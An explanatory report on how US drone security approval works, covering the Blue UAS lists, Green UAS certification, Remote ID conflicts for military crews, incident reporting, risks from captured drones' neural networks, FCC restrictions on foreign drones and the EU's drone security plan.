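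The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees the Pentagon's contracts with suppliers, has run the list since 3 December 2025. *DCMA Official Highlights Expedited Blue List Onboarding for Unmanned Systems Vendors* (Bennet, 2026) describes the list's three parts. Cleared covers complete drones, Select covers drones that came through a military partner or a competition, and Framework covers components and software.

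A Select drone comes with an authority to operate (the American security authorisation), which typically lasts 24 months, according to UAS Vision's *DIU Announces Two-Tiered System for Blue UAS*. Under the plan DIU announced in 2025, clearance only gives each armed service data to use when deciding whether to grant this authority, although DroneXL describes every cleared drone as having it.

Clearance applies to one configuration. If a police force fits a different radio or loads different software, the listing does not cover its drone until somebody assesses the change.

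Drones can also be removed from the list without failing a check. When DIU rebuilt the list in March 2025, it removed eight companies in about a week. Wingtra's *March 2025* (2025) attributes the removal of the company's mapping drones to DIU's shift towards drones for combat troops. The Ascent AeroSystems Spirit, also removed that month, was back on the list by September. Absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that a drone is insecure.

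### Green UAS and the cyber assessment

Civil customers have a similar scheme, Green UAS, from the industry's Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI). DIU's *AUVSI Launches Green UAS Cybersecurity Certification Program* describes it as mirroring Blue UAS, so its criteria give a fair idea of what the military assessment covers. HSToday's *AUVSI Launches Cybersecurity Certification Program for Commercial Drones* lists device security and the company's cyber hygiene among them. Assessors also examine remote operations and connectivity for drones that will not go on to the Blue list.

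An assessor would typically check whether the drone encrypts its radio link, whether it accepts software without the manufacturer's digital signature, and whether its app contacts undeclared servers. When assessing the manufacturer, they would want to know who can change the code.

The Pentagon accepts this evidence, and in July 2025 DIU began adding drones that had completed Green certification to the Cleared list. *AUVSI Announced as a Blue UAS Recognized Assessor* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), an AUVSI release, states that certification fully satisfied the Blue requirements of the time. AUVSI later split the Green scheme into two levels (Inside Unmanned Systems, *AUVSI Enhances Green UAS Program With New Tiers*).

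| Designation | What it covers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cleared | complete drones | purchase by the armed forces |
| Blue Select | drones from a military partner or a competition | purchase, with an authority to operate |
| Blue Framework | components and software | building new drones |
| Green Cleared | origin of parts, foreign ownership, cyber security | a quick route towards Blue Cleared |
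| Green Certified | deeper cyber checks, including remote operation | connected civil work, such as inspecting infrastructure |

Civil evidence transfers to military use unusually easily here because both schemes check much the same things about the same configuration. Who made a drone's radio, for example, does not depend on where the drone flies. Neither scheme is a substitute for measuring a neural network's error rate, which does vary with where the drone flies. AUVSI mentions operational safety among its requirements, but DroneXL stresses that Blue clearance does not assess airworthiness.

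### How the Pentagon loosened approval in 2025

On 10 July 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on removing barriers to buying small drones and training with them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DIU Outlines Immediate Updates to Blue UAS Lists* reports that DIU responded by accepting Green certification and recognising outside organisations as assessors. DIU also planned a checklist that generals, admirals and senior civilian officials could use to certify drones, components and software themselves.

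In one current route, the manufacturer first submits a checklist and hires a Recognized Assessor (Kaneshiro, 2026, *DCMA accelerates Blue List process*). DCMA may then list the drone based on the assessor's report. A DCMA specialist said the process can take as little as days, compared with months before (quoted in Kaneshiro, 2026, *DCMA conducts interagency Small Unmanned Aerial Systems, Blue List training*).

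The faster process relies heavily on the assessors, whom the manufacturers pay. One of the first three, AUVSI, also represents the drone industry. This gives DCMA a good reason to repeat some of the checks itself, although it does not make AUVSI's reports wrong.

Software updates have become faster too. A DIU official quoted in UAS Vision said that automated code scanning allowed updates in 24 to 96 hours, compared with 12 to 18 months for traditional programmes. Scanning can find known weaknesses in ordinary code, but retraining a neural network may change only its numerical weights and leave the code as it was, so a scanner could find nothing wrong with an update even if the network no longer recognised power cables.

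People can easily use the Blue list for more than its purpose, as an example from DCMA shows. DCMA staff asked the range control office at a military base how it approved drone flights. The office said it allowed drones on the list to fly and refused all others. DCMA's local commander took this as a sign that the list provides a common standard. The office may well apply other rules about where and when drones fly, but a check of origin and cyber security cannot show that a drone will stay in the air.

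### One drone in two versions

The American manufacturer Skydio sells the X10 drone and a defence version, the X10D, which joined the Cleared list in 2024. Shephard Media's *The growing importance of the Blue UAS Cleared List* reports army contracts for the X10D worth $12.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year and credits the listing with speeding them up. Skydio (2026) announced in July 2026 that the ordinary X10 had also joined the list, so a drone does not need a special military version to qualify.

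An army may still want changes that the list does not require. These changes vary between manufacturers, so the table uses an invented drone sold to both power companies and an army.

| Feature | Civil version | Military version | Evidence the army needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | bands shared with Wi-Fi | several bands, with a change of band under jamming | range, delay and jamming tests |
| Encryption | manufacturer's app manages the keys | army manages the keys | tests with lost, expired and wrong keys |
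| Data storage | manufacturer's cloud service | encrypted memory and army computers | proof that nothing reaches the cloud |
| Software updates | over the internet, within days | by hand, after army checks | tests of every version still in use |
| Identification | always broadcasts in flight | crew can switch it off | proof that the setting works and cannot change by accident |

The civil tests of the frame, motors and batteries still apply if the army flies the drone in a similar way, but the security changes can affect flight safety. If the new radio delivers commands half a second later, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels another 7.5 metres before it responds. Slow updates can also affect safety. The power company might get a fix for a dangerous fault within days, while some army units fly with the fault for weeks.

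### Broadcasting the pilot's position

Identification causes the most direct conflict. Civil rules in the United States and the EU require most drones to broadcast their identity and location, which is known as Remote ID. Under the American rule, a drone with built-in equipment must send a message at least once a second with an identifying number, its position, altitude and speed, and the position of its control station. People nearby can receive the message on a suitable phone, and police can use it to find the operator of a drone flying over an airport or a prison.

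In combat, the control station's position is the most dangerous part of the message. A drone flying at 15 metres per second is 900 metres away a minute later, but its pilot has probably not moved. Over a 20-minute flight, Remote ID would broadcast the pilot's position 1,200 times. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum decoded DJI's own identification signal, which is separate from Remote ID, and found that it also contained the pilot's location, unencrypted.

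The law exempts the armed forces. America's operating rule applies to drones that need civil registration, which military drones do not, and EU aviation law leaves military flights to each state. The exemption still leaves an engineering problem, because military crews must be able to switch the broadcast off quickly and reliably, and drones built to the American civil rule make that hard. The rule requires manufacturers to make the broadcast resistant to tampering and to prevent takeoff if the equipment fails its self-test.

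The simplest solution is separate software for the two versions, with digital signatures that stop civil owners from loading the military one. Each version would then need its own place on the Blue list. The military version also needs testing to check that it stays silent during an attack, because broadcasting reveals the crew, and that it broadcasts when it should on training flights at home. Police may take a silent drone for a hostile one and try to bring it down.

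### Incident reports and captured drones

Civil regulators want accidents reported so that other operators can avoid similar ones. Under the main American rules for small commercial drones, an operator must report an accident within ten days if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. EU operators must report deaths, serious injuries and incidents involving crewed aircraft, even if the drone has no certificate. If a certified aircraft has a dangerous fault, an authority can publish a mandatory correction that describes the fault.

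Suppose the hypothetical drone's obstacle-avoidance network often misses thin cables at dusk. The power company reports a crash, and the regulator warns other civil operators. If the army uses the same network, an opponent can read the warning and hang cables along the army drones' likely routes. The army would prefer to keep the flaw secret, but then other civil drones would keep hitting cables.

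Engineers who find a security weakness often fix it first and publish the details later. This works less well when one group updates slowly. If civil drones receive the fix in three days but the last army unit installs it after six weeks, publishing the details after 30 days leaves that unit exposed. The regulator could immediately issue a restriction, such as no flights near cables after sunset, and give the technical explanation later. An attentive opponent might still guess the reason, but civil operators need the restriction too much for the regulator to withhold it.

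A captured drone reveals more than any incident report. Someone who extracts its neural network can test thousands of camouflage patterns or decoys on a computer, without guessing how the drone would react. Manufacturers can encrypt the network and store the key in a chip that erases it when somebody opens the case. But the drone has to decrypt the network to use it, so someone may still be able to extract it from a drone that lands intact with its power on.

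Even good protection may not last long across a fleet. Suppose an opponent captures 100 drones a month and manages to extract the network from one in 200. If the attempts are independent, the chance that no copy leaks in six months is

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one does. One copy is enough if every drone carries the same network.

An opponent can buy a drone that is sold to civil customers instead of having to capture one. Training a separate network for military use would help, but that network would need its own safety tests, and inputs that deceive one network often deceive another trained on similar data. A military authority should therefore test the drone assuming that the opponent already has a copy of the network. Tamper protection can delay an opponent who tries to copy the network, but the drone's safety should not depend on it.

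### Restrictions on foreign drones in the civil market

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most equipment that contains a radio before anyone may import or sell it. It does not authorise new models of equipment on its Covered List, which the government considers an unacceptable security risk. On 22 December 2025, it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. Exemptions and further proposals followed.

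| Date | Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | all foreign-made drones and critical components join the Covered List | in force, with exemptions |
| 7 January 2026 | exemption for Blue-listed products and those that count as American under federal purchasing rules | runs until 1 January 2028 |
| 18 March 2026 | first conditional approvals of individual products | no end date if the company keeps to its plan and passes updated checks |
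| 17 July 2026 | proposed ban on importing and marketing already authorised products of nine companies | apparently undecided |
| 21 July 2026 | proposed ban on importing and selling "military-grade" foreign drones on the list | apparently undecided |

In its notice of 21 July, the FCC (2026) extended the January exemptions by a year and removed the end date of the conditional approvals. To keep an approval, a company must follow the plan for moving production to the United States that it included in its application. Toy drones are also exempt.

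The two proposals go further because they would affect products that already have authorisation. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) notes that the first would still let people fly equipment they own. The second would too. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the "military-grade" category could include drones with thermal cameras or laser scanners, crop sprayers, docking stations and any drone of 55 pounds (25 kg) or more. Power companies and farmers use much of this equipment. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) gave 2 September as the deadline for comments.

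### Europe's plan

The EU has so far focused more on identification and product security than on the country of manufacture. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), published on 11 February, announces a package of changes to the civil drone rules. One would extend registration and identification requirements to all drones above 100 grams. The Commission also wants to tie the ability to use a drone more closely to operator registration, so that nobody can fly a drone that authorities cannot identify. An army that bought a drone with this restriction would need a version without it.

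The Commission plans to start work with member states on a security risk assessment of drones and counter-drone equipment, including their computer and communications supply chains. Manufacturers should use trusted chips that resist tampering. An EU Trusted Drone Label would rely on independent third-party checks, much as Green UAS does.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will apply in full from December 2027 and cover most drones on the EU market. It excludes products made exclusively for defence, so the military version of a drone could be exempt from rules that apply to the civilian version.

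Most of the plan is still only proposed, and the label does not exist yet. The Commission also wants to promote standards that apply to both civil and military drones, building on work by EASA, the European Defence Agency and NATO. Shared standards would make it easier for armed forces to accept a civil label as evidence, though the plan does not require them to.

### Security or trade policy?

American country-of-origin rules for drones have a serious security argument behind them. A laboratory can examine a drone's software, but the manufacturer can change it later with an update. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and testing a product that is clean now cannot show what its manufacturer might have to do later. Excluding manufacturers under a hostile government's control is a reasonable precaution for the radio, software and data storage of a military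 drone.

Dependence on foreign parts is a separate danger from hacking. In October 2024, after China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone because its supplier was in China. The shortage would have been a problem for an army that needed replacement drones quickly.

The criticism that these rules are really trade policy applies much more strongly to the FCC's restrictions than to section 848. The FCC's restrictions cover drones from allied countries as well as from China. The exemption for domestic products depends mainly on making at least 65 per cent of the components by value in the United States, which is a poor measure of whether the remaining components could be used for spying. Conditional approvals depend partly on moving production to the United States. One went to a Swiss company's drone that counts stock inside warehouses. The FCC also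 lists more than $4 billion flowing to American drone companies among the benefits of its policy.

A domestic drone industry can itself be a security goal, since a country at war may need hundreds of thousands of drones. That need justifies subsidies and guaranteed orders more clearly than it justifies presuming that every foreign drone is dangerous. The FCC's restrictions are best understood as a mix of security and industrial policy. Section 848 is mainly a security rule, but it does not cover batteries, which Skydio had to ration.
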